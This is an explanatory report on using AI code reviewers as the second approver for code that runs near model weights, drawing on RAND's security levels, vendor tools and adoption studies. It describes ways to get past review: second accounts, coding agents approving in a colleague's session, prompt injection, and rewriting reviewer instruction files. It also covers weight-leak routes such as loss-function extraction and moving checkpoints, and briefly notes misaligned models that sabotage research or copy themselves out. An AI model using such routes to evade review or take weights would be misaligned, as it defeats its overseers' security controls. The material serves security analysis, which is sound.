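# AI-assisted code review and the second approver in secure research environments

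## Why does secure research code need a second approver, and why is the wait a problem?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program before the edit takes effect. Software teams use it mainly to catch bugs. In AI-assisted code review, a tool built on a language model, called an AI reviewer, does part of this work. It may comment on the edit, summarise it, estimate its risk or, under some policies, approve it.

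For some code, review is also a security control. A company that develops AI models may require a second person's approval before code runs near a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. RAND, an American policy research institute, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, data and know-how. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it without any of the developer's restrictions.

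But researchers change their code many times a day, and every approval takes time. AI reviewers could shorten the wait. It is harder to say whether a human approval still works as a check when a model has prepared it, because that depends on what the second approver is meant to prevent.

### From an edit to a running job

A researcher might want to fine-tune a model (train an existing model a little further) with a new filter on the data. The code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of every file. She edits her own copy and submits a change, which lists the lines she removed and added and includes a short explanation. (GitHub calls this a pull request and Meta calls it a diff.) Automated tests run. A second reviewer reads the change, asks for any corrections, and approves it. The repository then merges the change into the shared version, a build system packages the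 code, and a scheduler starts the job on machines that can load the model's weights.

The protection depends on that last step. If the scheduler also accepts code directly from her own copy, she can skip the reviewer. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the approval, and lists the usual ways to do so: using a "force submit" button, editing the files directly instead of through the standard tools, and exploiting flaws in the review system.

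### What the second person guards against

Under a two-person rule, no one can complete a sensitive action alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this dual authorization. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of controls for AI laboratories, reproduces NIST's wording. It says that two authorized individuals must approve the action, and that organisations should consider rotating the duty so that the same two people cannot easily collude.

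Applied to code, the rule covers several different dangers, the most ordinary of which is the honest mistake. According to RAND, a large portion of insider risk comes from people with no bad intent. It cites a 2023 incident in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Almost any second look helps against mistakes. The code's author wants the error found, so letting her pick the reviewer does little harm, and a good test suite might do as well as a colleague.

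A malicious insider wants his harmful code to go unnoticed. He can make it look like routine logging, send it to the least attentive colleague, or approve it from a second account if he has one. RAND's experts did not think such people were hard to recruit. On a rough average, they gave attackers in the class that includes cybercrime syndicates a 60 to 80 per cent chance of winning each targeted employee's cooperation by bribery or persuasion. The recruiter can lie about who he is and what he wants, so the employee may believe he is helping a cause he already supports.

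A code author whose account is stolen may be entirely loyal. RAND's example is the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with an old, unpatched flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. Once an attacker has an employee's credentials, they can do whatever those credentials allow. A compromised coding agent creates much the same risk. A coding agent is a language-model program that edits files and runs commands for a developer, usually with that developer's permissions, and an attacker may be able to steer it by planting instructions in text it reads. The model itself may also be the source of the trouble. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

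A second approval protects against insiders and stolen accounts only if it comes from a party the author does not control. If a researcher's credentials also let her approve changes, or her coding agent can press the approve button in a colleague's session, an attacker who takes over her account can supply both approvals, and the repository's record will show two names even though one party did everything. To prevent this, the rule must force the attacker to compromise a second person, on a second machine, with separate credentials. It cannot rely on the author wanting her work checked, because an attacker does not want that.

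### How research code can leak weights

A secure research environment is a restricted set of machines and repositories where research code can access protected assets such as model weights. RAND treats research as one of five settings in which a company must protect a model. It uses the term mainly for work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, and excludes research on small models.

A program has to load a model's weights into memory to run it, and code running beside them with sufficient permissions can read them. That code can leak the weights without copying a file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight by its position in the model, which looks harmless but can leak the weights if someone calls it billions of times. RAND's subtler example uses the "loss", a number computed during training that measures how wrong the model's output is. If researchers can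 supply any loss function and see the result, an engineer can use it to extract the weights, for instance by defining the "loss" as the value of one weight. Both examples resemble code that researchers write for good reasons.

Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorized operations into a channel for stealing data. A reviewer who reads changes one at a time may miss such an attack, because two changes merged a week apart could create the channel with nothing wrong in either.

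Then there is the sheer amount of code. IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the codebases of leading laboratories at up to billions of lines. Nobody can check all of that against a determined adversary. RAND's answer is to shrink the part that matters: researchers reach the weights only through a small, hardened interface, and the strictest review falls on the code of that interface. It describes three forms:

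- Researchers use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for extraction.
- Researchers run any code they like, on a server that limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take about 1,000 months to remove, or about 100 if one follows RAND's advice to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller.
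- Researchers work freely inside an isolated room or network, with no connections out and no storage devices carried in or out.

The last two are especially important for the waiting problem because they replace some code review with limits on what the code can do. But many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), fit none of the three because they give full access to the weights.

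### What RAND recommends at each level

RAND sorts its recommendations into five cumulative security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand. It first recommends a second approver for code at level 3.

| Level | Attackers | What RAND asks for on approval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limits on code and weights, and a log of access to the weights; no second approver |
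| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware-key login and a reviewable record for sensitive interactions; NIST's guidelines on secure software development; no second approver named |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | At least two people approve updates to sensitive code, with no bypass; security staff review sensitive actions before they run |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A minimum delay, for example 24 hours, between proposing and approving a change to the weight interface |
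| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody interacts with the system alone; several people approve any extraction of information from the isolated network |

The jump between levels 2 and 3 reflects a difference in threat models. Level 2 excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The delay at level 4 is meant to stop an attacker who has beaten the two-person rule. Someone who controls several employees' devices could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from another overnight, so RAND wants enough time for other people to notice the change and block it.

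The level 3 wording is ambiguous in two places. "Approved by at least two people" could mean the code's author and one colleague, or two colleagues besides the author. "Sensitive" could cover every experiment that touches the weights, or only the interface in front of them. RAND's general definition of a sensitive interaction includes any code that can access the weights, which supports the broad reading. But RAND's output-limited servers exist so that researchers can run arbitrary code spontaneously, which makes little sense if two people must approve each script, so the narrow reading seems better. A laboratory's choice between these readings probably affects how long its researchers wait more than any tool it buys.

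RAND bases this advice on interviews with about thirty experts and says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. They disagreed most about the level 4 and 5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

Later proposals have tightened some controls and loosened others. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, put the weights in "Weight Enclaves" where only tested and cryptographically signed code runs. They prohibit interactive coding there, so a researcher cannot type a command, look at the result and type another. They also want two people to authorize critical operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. On the wider network outside the enclaves, they allow code that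 has not passed full human review to run in confined machines with limited privileges, so that prototyping stays fast. Their main use case is AI models that write and run research experiments themselves.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress to the list of things to protect. These are found in source code and experimental systems as well as in people's heads. If they need protection, the second reviewer's access to the code is itself a security risk, which gives a company a reason to keep the number of eligible reviewers small. RAND describes this framework as descriptive rather than prescriptive.

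### What laboratories say they do

Less has been confirmed about actual practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in May 2025 that its new protections included two-party authorization for access to model weights, "enhanced change management protocols", a list of the only programs allowed to run on staff devices, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In its accompanying report, Anthropic presents these as defences against non-state attackers and concedes that the first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect. This is the company's own account, and it does not establish that a second person reads each research change. The two-party authorization covers access to weights, and "change management" can mean anything from a ticket to a line-by-line review.

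Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though she added that nobody states this publicly. If she was right, most had not fully reached the level at which RAND first asks for two approvers. Many of them surely review code anyway, but ordinary review often allows the bypasses that RAND wants closed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at frontier AI organisations do not reach level 5.

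### Where the time goes

Approval latency is the time from asking for review to receiving approval. It has three parts: waiting until a reviewer opens the change, the reviewer's reading, and the author's rework when the reviewer wants something altered. Rework sends the change back to the reviewer, so the author waits again. For a change that needs two rounds:

latency = wait₁ + read₁ + rework + wait₂ + read₂

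As an invented but plausible example, suppose a change goes through two rounds of review, each with a 90-minute wait and a 10-minute reading, with 15 minutes of rework in between. The process takes 215 minutes, 180 of them spent waiting. A tool that halves the reading time saves 10 minutes, while one that catches the problem before the reviewer sees it saves 115 by removing the second round.

Security requirements lengthen each part of the wait. Few people are allowed to see the code, so fewer reviewers are free at any moment. Looking for a concealed attack takes longer than looking for a bug. RAND's level 3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions, which RAND says may introduce a significant delay.

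A team that ships a product every week can absorb a 215-minute wait for approval. The wait is about 9 per cent of a 40-hour week, and the developers can usually work on something else in the meantime. Each hour, the researcher described earlier edits her experiment, runs the job, looks at the result and decides what to try next, so she completes eight rounds in an eight-hour day. If each round also has to wait 215 minutes for approval, she completes fewer than two. She can't start the next experiment while she waits, because it depends on the result she does not yet have. She would probably have discarded most of her changes by the evening, so the reviewer spends much of his effort on code that won't be used.

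The researcher can partly avoid the wait in three ways. She can ask for approval of a whole range of settings at once, if she knows in advance what she will want to vary. She can bundle several ideas into one change, but then the reviewer has more to read and an unwelcome line is easier to miss. Or the laboratory can let her work without prior approval in a confined or output-limited environment, as both RAND and the SL5 draft allow in some form. The draft's version does not cover research that needs direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues place fine-tuning and interpretability inside the enclaves, where every new piece of code must be tested and signed first.

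Some of the wait is also deliberate. If a laboratory applies RAND's 24-hour delay to its weight interface, a faster reviewer, human or machine, cannot shorten that delay without again giving an attacker the chance to act overnight.

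## What does an AI reviewer do between submission and approval?

An AI reviewer usually runs while a change is waiting for human review and posts its comments on the page that the second reviewer will open. Some authors also run the tool before they submit.

AI reviewers differ a lot in how much work they do between submission and approval. According to Anthropic's manual for its Code Review tool, a review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. GitHub says its Copilot code review usually takes less than 30 seconds.

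### From the change to the comments

The tool first collects its material. According to GitHub, Copilot starts from the changed lines and the pull request's metadata. That is rarely enough, because whether an edit is correct often depends on code it doesn't touch. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple remedy from when models were older and smaller. The Ericsson tool fetched the changed lines of a Java program, used a parser to find the whole function around them, and asked a model to criticize that function. This approach leaves out the code that calls the function and the settings it runs with.

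Newer tools search more widely. Copilot can gather code, directory structure and references from across the project. Teams can also attach conventional checkers such as CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of vulnerability (GitHub, 2025). Anthropic's tool examines each change in the context of the full codebase.

Teams steer both products with plain-text instruction files in the repository. Anthropic's tool copies one of these, REVIEW.md, word for word into every prompt as the highest-priority instructions, and the file can list folders where the tool should post no findings. Copilot reads similar files. Since July 2026, it has read them from the author's edited copy of the code instead of the shared version, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them (GitHub, 2026). But this also lets authors rewrite the instructions for reviewing their own changes. The second reviewer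 would see that edit among the changed lines, unless the author undoes it after Copilot finishes. By default, Copilot does not review again when the author adds new edits.

The tool then prompts the model to review the change. Anthropic runs several agents (separate runs of a model that can open files and use tools) in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. GitHub offers a cheaper level for glaring issues and a deeper one for complex or security-sensitive code. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) lists a third level, launched at the end of November 2026, that combines independent AI reviewers. Adding reviewers does not always uncover more problems, though. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed developers who had put several agents on one change and found that the agents sometimes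 caught the same issues.

The agents first list candidate findings, many of which may be wrong. Anthropic's tool then checks each one against what the code does and drops the false ones. The company calls this step adversarial verification, in a post quoted by ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. Teams can make the check stricter, for instance by requiring every claim about behaviour to cite a file and line. The check probably works better for ordinary bugs than for concealed attacks, because a crash is easy to demonstrate from the code, but an agent may rightly be suspicious of where a file is sent and be unable to prove from the code alone that anything is wrong.

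The tool then merges duplicates, ranks what is left and posts it. Anthropic sorts findings into "Important" (fix before merging), "Nit" (minor) and "Pre-existing" (a bug that was already there). Copilot labels its comments high, medium or low. In both products, the second reviewer sees an overview, plus comments on specific lines.

Findings from Anthropic's tool never block a merge by themselves, although a team can write a script that blocks the merge if there are any important findings. A review that crashes or times out doesn't block the merge either. If a page has no comments, the tool may have found nothing or may never have finished, so the reviewer has to check the status line.

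Some tools also make the corrections. Copilot's comments have a button that sends the problem to a coding agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes Anthropic's PR Steward, which responds to review comments and failing tests, pushes new code, and posts a note on what it changed and how to undo it. This shortens the rework, but the second reviewer may then read code that the author has never looked at.

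A 20-minute review takes up a third of the time between changes for the researcher who changes her experiment every hour. It adds no delay if her colleague would have taken 90 minutes to open the change anyway, but it adds 20 minutes if he is free immediately and prefers to wait for the findings. At Anthropic's average prices, eight reviews a day would cost $120 to $200.

Secure research environments complicate the use of AI reviewers. Anthropic's managed service runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, so another company using it would have to send its code to Anthropic. Copilot's reviews now run behind a firewall by default, but the firewall did not work on customers' own machines when GitHub introduced it, and a laboratory with valuable model weights would probably want to use its own machines. Administrators can also hide chosen folders from Copilot (GitHub, 2026). A laboratory might well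 hide its most sensitive code, which would prevent the AI reviewer from reading the code that most needs review.

### Five uses, from a private check to an approval

The same pipeline can serve the author, the second reviewer or neither. The human task it replaces determines how much work it saves and what it can hide.

The least intrusive use is to check the author's change before she submits it. Anthropic's tool can review the change on her own computer and, if she wishes, apply the fixes. Copilot can review edits she has not yet saved to the repository's history. This can remove a whole round of review, which took 115 of the 215 minutes in the earlier example. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues at a large software company rated a review step before submission, by the author or by a tool, as the most helpful strategy listed, though they were reporting their impressions, not measured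 time. The reviewer still reads the whole change but doesn't learn what the tool flagged earlier. That doesn't hurt an honest author, but it means a malicious one can rewrite her code until the tool flags nothing and only then submit it.

An AI reviewer writes summaries for the second reviewer. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they used AI in reviewing, and 79 per cent of the 996 who answered used it to understand a change and guide their review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of two ways of offering this help at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten developers each reviewed one change with an assistant that supplied a summary and points of concern at the start, and another with an assistant that answered only when asked. They generally preferred to have the summary first, especially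 for large or unfamiliar changes. The trial did not test which version helped them find more defects.

A summary cuts reading time, which was only 20 of the 215 minutes in the earlier example. It might also shorten the wait if reviewers put off changes that look hard to understand. The danger is that the summary omits something, because the reviewer can discover the omission only by reading the change itself, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

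Flagging attaches a concern to a particular line. If the author fixes the problem before the second approver looks at the code, the flag saves a round of review, much like a check before submission. If the approver sees the flag first, it may save some searching. But earlier research found that highlighted lines can lead reviewers to miss other important areas. This is partly why Aðalsteinsson and colleagues kept one version of their assistant silent until asked.

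A reviewer can infer less from the absence of flags on a small change than on a large one. According to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026), the company's tool found something in 84 per cent of its own changes of more than 1,000 lines, and in 31 per cent of those under 50 lines. No findings is therefore the normal result for a small change, even though a small change can easily include a line that sends weights to the wrong place.

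Ranking determines what the reviewer looks at first. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25 per cent used AI to prioritise parts of a change and 13 per cent used it to prioritise between changes. Prioritising between changes affects how long each one waits. Suppose one change takes 60 minutes to read and another takes 5. If the reviewer starts with the long one, the short one waits an hour, and the average wait before reading is 30 minutes. Starting with the short one cuts the average to 2.5 minutes, but the total reading time stays the same. Ranking saves reviewing time only if some changes then get a lighter review or none. A dangerous change that is ranked low can then be missed, because the reviewer expects it to be harmless and looks at it only quickly.

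Approving changes takes over more of the human reviewer's role than anything else an AI reviewer does. A separate Anthropic agent, Claude Approvals, can approve changes that a team's written policy allows, and Copilot gained a similar ability in September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that the feature is off by default. Once a team turns it on, Copilot's approval can count towards the number the repository requires, and new edits cancel that approval. Where the tool supplies the only required approval, the change doesn't have to wait for a person, and a second person may not have seen it.

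Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, even when Copilot cannot approve it. The second reviewer can therefore read that assessment before making their own.

If a team's rule only counts approvals, a bot can take the place of the second person. Anthropic warns in its training material for engineering teams that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number. Anthropic advises teams to require approval from each file's designated owners, make sure those owners are people, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

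### A data loader and a checkpoint path

Consider an invented change with the title "Speed up data loading". A researcher has rewritten 140 lines of the data loader, the code that feeds training examples to the model. She has also edited one line in the job's settings. A minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one:

```
- checkpoint_dir: /protected/ckpt/run-417
+ checkpoint_dir: /shared/scratch/run-417
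```

A checkpoint is a copy of the model, including its weights, that the job saves during training so that it can resume after a crash. The edit therefore moves a series of copies of the weights from a protected store to a folder that, in this example, most of the company can read. She may have had an innocent reason, such as a full disk, but an insider preparing to steal the weights would write the same line.

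| Output | What the second reviewer reads | What he still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Fetches batches earlier and caches processed text, reducing idle time during training." | That the change touches checkpoints at all |
| Flag | On the new line: "Checkpoints now go to a shared folder. Is this intended?" | Who can read the folder, and why she moved them |
| Risk score | "5 per cent" | Which lines carry the risk, and whether it is a crash or a leak |

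The summary is accurate, describes 140 of the 141 edited lines, and agrees with the title, so nothing in it would make a reviewer suspicious. He would probably check whether the new loader skips examples or shuffles them wrongly, find that it works, and approve. He would not learn that the weights are now also stored in a second place, that the copies may stay there long after the job ends, or that the protected store's log may not record who reads them. A summary that listed every change in where the job reads and writes would help much more than one that described the main purpose of the edit.

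The flag is the most useful of the three, but it may not appear. Anthropic's tool looks by default for bugs that would break production, and this edit breaks nothing because the new path is valid and the job will run. To catch the problem, the tool needs information about which folder is protected. A team can supply this with a rule in its instruction file that checkpoints must stay under the protected path, but a ten-line script could enforce the same rule without a language model.

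A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. Suppose the new loader has a 5 per cent chance of crashing a run, at a cost of $10,000, and the new path has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking weights worth $100 million. These numbers are invented too. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − (0.95 × 0.999) ≈ 5.1%

Without the path edit the score would be 5.0 per cent, so the dangerous line barely changes it. But multiplying each chance by its cost gives an expected loss of $500 from the loader and $100,000 from the path. A score based only on likelihood would rank this change alongside any other edit that might crash a job. Even if the score were weighted by cost, the reviewer couldn't do much with it without knowing which line it came from.

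### What the tools get wrong

The checkpoint example involves a missed issue, which was also the most common complaint in the survey by Newman and colleagues. Of the developers who answered, 54 per cent said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. The corresponding figures were 53 per cent for comments that were too long or complex, 35 per cent for inaccurate comments, and 32 per cent for comments that lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. These are shares of developers, who used various tools, so they do not give the error rate of any one product. The figure for missed issues may well be too low, since developers can only report misses that somebody later noticed.

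Anthropic's own number looks far better. Its engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the tool's findings as incorrect, InfoQ reported. The two results are compatible because Anthropic counted findings, and an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not mark it as incorrect. The number also covers only what the tool posted, so a tool could score perfectly while missing most of the bugs. In a post quoted by ITPro, Anthropic warns that Claude Ship, the suite that includes Code Review, may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

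False alarms can add to the delay the tool is meant to reduce, because the author has to investigate each one and may make an edit that needs another review. One developer told Newman and colleagues about comments that made no sense but sounded plausible enough for people to change the code and introduce new problems. In the survey, 28 per cent said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time.

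Verbosity causes harm more gradually. An interviewee said the first version of one review bot was so noisy that people were going to ignore it. Anthropic suggests that teams cap the number of minor comments and give the rest as a count. Ramesh and colleagues had already had the same problem with their older models, which tended to be wordy. Nine Ericsson developers tried their tool for fifteen days. Four complained that it sometimes only explained the code, three that it focused on irrelevant areas, and two that it was factually wrong. Four said it saved them time.

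Better models will probably reduce those errors. Missing knowledge of the project is partly a different problem, because a model can't use a fact it hasn't been given. Anthropic's training material gives an example from an insurer's website, where a change made a page request data every time it redrew itself. The code looked ordinary, but the AI reviewer flagged it because the team's written plan, stored in the repository, required the page to keep a copy of the data. The older system behind the page could handle only 50 requests a second. Someone reading only the changed lines would not have seen that requirement.

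Much of what a reviewer knows is unwritten, and writing it down can cause problems. One developer told Newman and colleagues that agents sometimes treated a recorded decision as stricter than the team had intended, which created more friction than it removed. In a laboratory, notes that explain which folders hold weights and who can read them would help an AI reviewer catch the checkpoint edit, but they would also help an intruder who got into the repository.

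## How widely were AI reviewers used between 2024 and 2026?

AI reviewers were mostly experiments in 2024, but they spread quickly. By the summer of 2026, nearly every developer surveyed at one large software company had seen an AI reviewer comment on a change, and some tools could approve changes as well as comment on them.

### From trials to approvals

GitHub started building Copilot code review in 2024. In June of that year OpenAI had CriticGPT, an early model for criticising code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for real deployment. The Ericsson trial belongs to the same early stage, since its tool ran on models from 2023. Ramesh and colleagues found that only two of the nine developers used the tool regularly, five used it sometimes and two used it only once.

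AI reviewers began commenting routinely on pull requests in 2025. GitHub (2025) opened Copilot code review to all Copilot subscribers in February, presenting it as a way for authors to start improving their code while they waited for a human reviewer. Over a million developers had used it by its full launch in April, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025). By October, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Microsoft's internal tool covered up to 90 per cent of pull requests, according to Winaero's *Microsoft expands use of AI in code reviews*, though "up to" leaves the typical figure unclear.

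In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Usage had grown tenfold in under a year, and more than 12,000 organisations ran the tool automatically on every pull request. Two months later, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reported that more than one in five reviews "now involve an agent". The March wording is probably safer to rely on because it covers only Copilot, and the share for all AI reviewers should be higher.

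GitHub's one-in-five figure is a share of reviews, not of changes. If every change received four human reviews and one from Copilot, Copilot would review every change but account for only a fifth of the reviews. Converting the figure into a share of changes requires knowing how many reviews each change gets.

During 2026, some companies also stopped requiring a person to approve code changes. OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, published in February, describes a team whose coding agents revise a change until all the agent reviewers approve it. People may review the team's pull requests but don't have to. StrongDM, which makes access-control software, went further and told its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans," according to Newman and colleagues. They also cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, an open-source operating system project, that require human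 review of every pull request.

The large vendors moved more slowly. In March, Anthropic said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". It later released Claude Approvals as part of Claude Ship. In May, GitHub advised treating Copilot's review as a prerequisite for human review, not a replacement. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent, and in September it let Copilot approve pull requests.

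The best evidence on individual use comes from the survey by Newman and colleagues, which ran from 29 July to 21 August 2026. Of 2,590 respondents, 93 per cent had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82 per cent had used AI for review themselves. Four-fifths of those users, or roughly two-thirds of all respondents, did so at least half the time. Only 1 per cent had no experience of AI review.

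These figures probably overstate use across the industry. The respondents all worked for one company that gave them wide access to AI and encouraged them to experiment. Only 9 per cent of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The figures also don't measure how much of the reviewing was done by the tools that respondents had used.

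### One company's review record

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed that shift in the records of an unnamed business software company with several hundred engineers and no limits on spending for AI coding tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

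The company met its target in the tenth month. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used the fact that developers took up the tools at different times. Their basic model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ · Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ · Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of changes that developer i submitted in month t, and αᵢ is that developer's usual level. Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer used an AI coding tool, and Post equals 1 after the target was set. The last term, εᵢₜ, is whatever the model leaves unexplained. β₁ measures how each developer's output changed with AI use, compared with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design.

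A stricter version compares developers only within the same calendar month and also tracks how much each had used AI up to then. It predicts that output would rise to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026 (an increase of 0.38 in natural log terms). The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and other estimation methods gave smaller effects.

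That design applies to how much code people wrote. For review capacity and coverage, He and colleagues could only compare one company before and after, so they report the trends without estimating how much AI caused. The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
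| Changes a month, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with human approval but no human comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Within months of the target, AI reviewers had begun to cover more changes than human reviewers did. Thirty-two per cent of changes had no human review and 16 per cent had no AI review, so at least 16 per cent of all changes had only AI review.

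The number of changes without human review grew faster than their percentage because the company was also producing more changes. If all the comparisons start from the same months, for every 100 changes the company used to produce, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, it produced 310 changes in the same time, and about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. People also reviewed more changes, about 211 compared with 89, but the total number of changes grew faster.

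Most of the extra human reviewing was approvals without comment, which He and colleagues call silent approvals. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. The share of changes that were silently approved stayed at about half, so the increase appears only in the count per person.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, particularly if the AI reviewer has already raised the obvious problems and the author has fixed them. Counting written comments, however, may overstate human review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 23 per cent of those asked how they used AI for review said they had it post comments automatically, unedited. If such a comment is posted under a person's name, a study like this one may record it as human.

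The company's overall time from first edit to merging fell because fewer changes received written human comments, not because reviewers read faster. Among the changes that did receive them, He and colleagues found that the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, months before GitHub offered approval by Copilot.

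He and colleagues regard their productivity results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories. The changes in review may be unusual for the same reasons. A company with a stricter approval rule could have had a longer review queue instead of less human review.

### Why reverts are a poor test of security review

He and colleagues did not find that more bad code got through as humans read less of it. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) made up a slightly smaller share of all changes by the end. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The difference within seven days was 0.3 percentage points, well within chance.

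This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. They warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintenance costs, and that the growing number of changes dilutes the share that are reverted. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for changes of all kinds, which could mean that quality fell. The data cannot show whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones.

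Reverts are a much weaker measure of security. Developers revert a change when they notice that it has caused trouble, so an attack that stays hidden adds nothing to the revert rate. They would notice a crash within hours but would have no reason to undo the earlier edit that sent checkpoints to a shared folder. Weaker review could even lower the rate if fewer people understand the code well enough to notice problems.

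Discovered attacks would barely change the revert share either. If ten of the 196,212 changes had been malicious and the company had reverted all of them, the share would have risen by about 0.005 percentage points, which ordinary month-to-month variation would hide. Reverting the code also would not recover any model weights that had already been stolen.

We would also expect a flat rate if AI reviewers had become good at catching ordinary bugs while people stopped looking for anything else. Testing whether security review held up would require planting harmful changes and counting how many the reviewers stopped, which He and colleagues did not do.

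### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their own code

Both companies say that AI reviews almost all of their internal changes. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer checks every pull request, and many engineers also run it before submitting. Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. This is good evidence that the comments are often useful, although engineers may also make a harmless edit just to resolve a comment.

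OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues say a finding should be worth more than it costs to check, and they want findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For most code, this favours leaving doubtful problems unreported. For code near model weights, it should favour reporting them because, as in the checkpoint example, even a tiny chance of a leak can justify a great deal of checking. Teams can adjust this balance, but Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI uses a different setting for its most sensitive code.

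Anthropic said in March 2026 that it ran its Code Review tool on nearly every pull request, and that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 per cent. The increase, which Anthropic attributes to the tool, does not necessarily contradict the apparently opposite finding by He and colleagues, who counted only comments by people. Anthropic said it needed the tool because code output per engineer had grown 200 per cent in a year and reviewers were skimming many changes instead of reading them closely.

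Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes later use in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. He calls Claude the company's "primary creator and reviewer" of code. He says Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, and an internal version of a product called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code. He also says human engineers keep final approval, but these figures don't show how closely they read the code.

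All of these are companies' accounts of products they sell, and they describe ordinary software development. Trębacz and colleagues come closest to research when they say that the reviewer has "protected high-value experiments", but they do not say from what. A bug that would have wasted an expensive training run is at least as likely as a security problem. Neither their account nor Anthropic's March announcement mentions environments that hold model weights, and Clinton's percentages are for the company's code as a whole.

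If OpenAI means "every" pull request literally, that includes changes to code that runs near weights. But a researcher may type commands directly into a machine or run a script that never becomes a pull request. Anthropic's "nearly every" allows exceptions, which could be trivial changes or the most sensitive repositories. AI reviewers probably read at least some of the code that later runs near the weights, since researchers often develop it in ordinary repositories first. No public documentation shows whether either laboratory uses AI reviewers as part of the approval for running that code.

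## Do AI reviewers shorten the wait for approval?

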